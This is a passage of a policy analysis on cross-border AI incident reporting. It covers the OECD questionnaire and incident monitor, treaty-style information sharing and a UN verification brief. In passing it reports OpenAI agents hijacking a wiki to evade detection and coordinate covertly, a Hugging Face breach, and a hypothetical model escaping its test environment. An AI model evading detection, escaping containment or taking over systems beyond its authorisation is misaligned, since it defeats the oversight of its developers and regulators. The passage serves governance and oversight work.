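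Version 2.0 makes comparison easier by combining tick-boxes with written answers, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains. It also includes questions about AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model.

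That looks like a serious gap, given what OpenAI's agents did once they reached an internal server and the internet. But the figures cover only what organisations wrote, and some of the other 18 may do such assessments without mentioning them. The figures also give the school and the transport operator the same weight as OpenAI. The OECD should publish separate results for the few frontier developers, whose answers matter most to governments.

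Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. That would help, but the OECD has to be careful how much it demands of companies. When University of Tokyo researchers suggested scoring or ranking the reports, some of the companies they interviewed objected, and a company that dislikes its score can stop filing.

### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD also runs an AI incident monitor, which collects press articles and uses AI to summarise them. It doesn't depend on company filings, so it appears to be the independent record the questionnaire lacks.

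The OECD's entries on the wiki incident show that an international body's own records can contain errors. OpenAI's agents took over the site in the spring and early summer of 2026, but *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no date and combines the incident with the attack on Hugging Face.

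Most likely, some articles mentioned "May" or "spring" without a year and the software filled one in. An official who used these entries to work out how long OpenAI had stayed silent could get more than two years or more than three, depending on the entry, when the true figure was a few months at most. The 2024 entry also presents as fact that OpenAI knew for weeks, a claim Reuters had attributed to unnamed sources.

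The monitor also has at least three entries for one incident, and it seems to have two for the US restriction on Anthropic's models in June (the OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) and *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026)). Such duplicates make it risky to measure trends with the monitor. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports that the number of incidents and hazards in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. AI incidents have very probably become more common, but some of the rise may come from duplicates and from journalists writing more about AI.

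More basically, the monitor can't know about an incident before the press does. Journalists learned of the wiki from the Nightingale Collective, and the monitor learned of it from journalists, so the monitor's three entries and all the articles behind them count as roughly one source.

Human editors make fewer mistakes of this kind but take longer. The human-edited AI Incident Database (2026) warned that its categories don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Several notable incidents from late July also missed the cut-off for its summer round-up.

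The OECD's monitor is still useful for finding articles, including foreign ones that officials would otherwise never have seen. It could become a better record if it included companies' own reports. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes an OECD reporting framework meant to bring mandatory and voluntary reports into the monitor. If each entry showed the date the company reported beside the date the press reported, an error by either would be easy to spot.

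### Comparing what a company tells different governments

Suppose a developer's model escapes from its test environment on 5 July, and the developer describes the incident to several recipients.

| Recipient | What the developer reports | What a comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The model escaped on 5 July | – |
| Japanese authorities | No model escaped before August | A clear contradiction |
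| California | Nothing | Perhaps nothing, if the incident fell below the state's threshold |
| OECD | "We share incident information when appropriate" | Nothing, because the answer fits any facts |

Neither Brussels nor Tokyo could find the contradiction alone, but comparing the reports they receive takes little effort and raises the chance of detection. In the running example, suppose a foreign authority has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed incident by itself and a 30% chance of hearing about it from the developer's home government, which the developer has told the truth. The chance of detection then rises to about 37%, which is enough to make the developer report the incident to the foreign authority even if that authority can expect to collect only half its fine.

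However, as in the two-audience model, the developer may then tell its home government less. That government might reasonably agree to share dates and the number of incidents but refuse to pass on a company's early guesses.

Different definitions also make company reports harder to interpret. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, defines information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. A developer could therefore truthfully say it shares information about incidents without having reported any. Authorities could avoid some of this confusion by giving each incident a common reference number and asking the company which other governments it has told.

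Sometimes a company reports to only one government. Anthropic promised in 2025 to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The promise didn't include notifying other governments, so they would have no notice of their own to compare. If the home government classifies what it receives, its officials can't freely share it.

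### Agreements to share confidential information

Confidential business information is easier to share than classified information. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give them. It also lets them share this information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

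It is unclear whether any such arrangement for frontier AI is in force. The AI Office agreed in November 2024 to cooperate with Singapore on AI safety, including by exchanging information, but a general promise to cooperate may not meet Article 78's standard. The article also refers to "regulatory authorities" of other countries. The OECD isn't one, and strictly speaking, neither is the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So the EU may lack a clear legal route for sending a confidential report to the bodies best able to understand it.

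Regulators can share a company's confidential reports with each other if the company consents. Companies seeking merger approval in several countries often sign waivers that let the competition authorities discuss their files. The AI Office could ask signatories of the Code of Practice for a similar waiver covering incident reports. The EU also has a precedent with the US FDA, which agreed in 2017 to share confidential inspection reports, including trade secrets, with European drug regulators.

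Securities regulators have gone much further. About 130 of them have signed a 2002 memorandum on sharing information from their international organisation, IOSCO. If the Dutch regulator suspects insider trading through an account in Singapore, it can explain its suspicion to Singapore's regulator, which then obtains the bank and brokerage records and the account owner's name for it. Singapore can't use bank secrecy as a reason to refuse, and the Dutch regulator must keep the records confidential and use them only for the purposes the memorandum allows. Regulators made 56 requests in 2003 and were making more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

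IOSCO's memorandum works because a regulator can't sign until the other regulators have confirmed that its country's law lets it obtain and share the records. Many AI institutes would fail that test because they see only what developers choose to show them. Governments would have to give them legal powers before they could sign a similar agreement, and that may be the most useful effect of copying IOSCO.

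The securities regulators' memorandum also has limits that would matter for AI. A regulator can refuse a request on grounds of national interest. China's securities regulator signed in 2007, yet American regulators spent years trying to get Chinese audit files. A regulator also can't request a file on an incident it has never heard of. An AI memorandum should therefore also require each authority that receives an incident report to tell the others, even if it shares only the company's name and the date.

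### The UN brief and a scheme for reporting training runs

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 paper by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight". It names four ways an international system might check developers' claims: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, security features in chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Current methods can't reliably verify a model's inner workings, but they can, or soon could, verify how much computing power a developer uses, where that computing power is located, and whether the developer followed a promised safety test.

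The brief also describes a reporting scheme that could give an international body a direct role. A developer would notify its host government or the international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check that the developer had done so before giving it access to the chips. The scheme would start with large training runs and could grow into a licensing system in which only certified developers could rent enough computing power for such runs.

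This scheme has an advantage over the Hiroshima questionnaire, because a developer can't start training without notifying the body. But Google owns much of the computing power it uses, so it would be checking its own notification. A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the system, as the brief acknowledges. And the scheme covers training, whereas the Hugging Face breach happened during a test of models that OpenAI had already trained. The body would learn that a model existed, which is useful, but would still depend on the developer to report what the model did.

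Chips that verify their own use could eventually fill some of these gaps, but experts disagree widely about when, or whether, they can be developed. The most optimistic estimate in the brief is that developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it can't be done.

### Reporting through the home government or directly

The brief leaves open whether developers should notify their host government or the international body, and the choice matters a lot.

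Reporting requirements are easier to enforce through the home government, which can demand records, search offices and collect fines. If a developer reported directly to a body with none of these powers, the collection rate in the running example would be zero. Governments are also more likely to accept a system that lets them remove military secrets before passing reports on. For similar reasons, the IAEA gets its declarations from states, not from the companies that run nuclear plants. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI, in which an international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI rather than individual companies.

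Governments can also leave things out. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had declared its nuclear material to the IAEA and passed its inspections, also had a secret weapons programme. A government with a leading AI developer has commercial and intelligence reasons to withhold information. Suppose a developer tells its home government about eight of ten incidents, and the government passes on four of those. The international body can't tell whether the developer or the government withheld the other six. If the developer reports directly to the international body, it is at least clear who is responsible for an omission.

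Ideally, the developer would send the same report to its home government and the international body at the same time, under a home law that punishes false statements to either. The government could have a few days to black out genuine secrets before the body opened its copy, but it would have to leave the date, the company's name and the number of blacked-out passages visible. The body would then know which government to ask about them, even if it couldn't force that government to answer.
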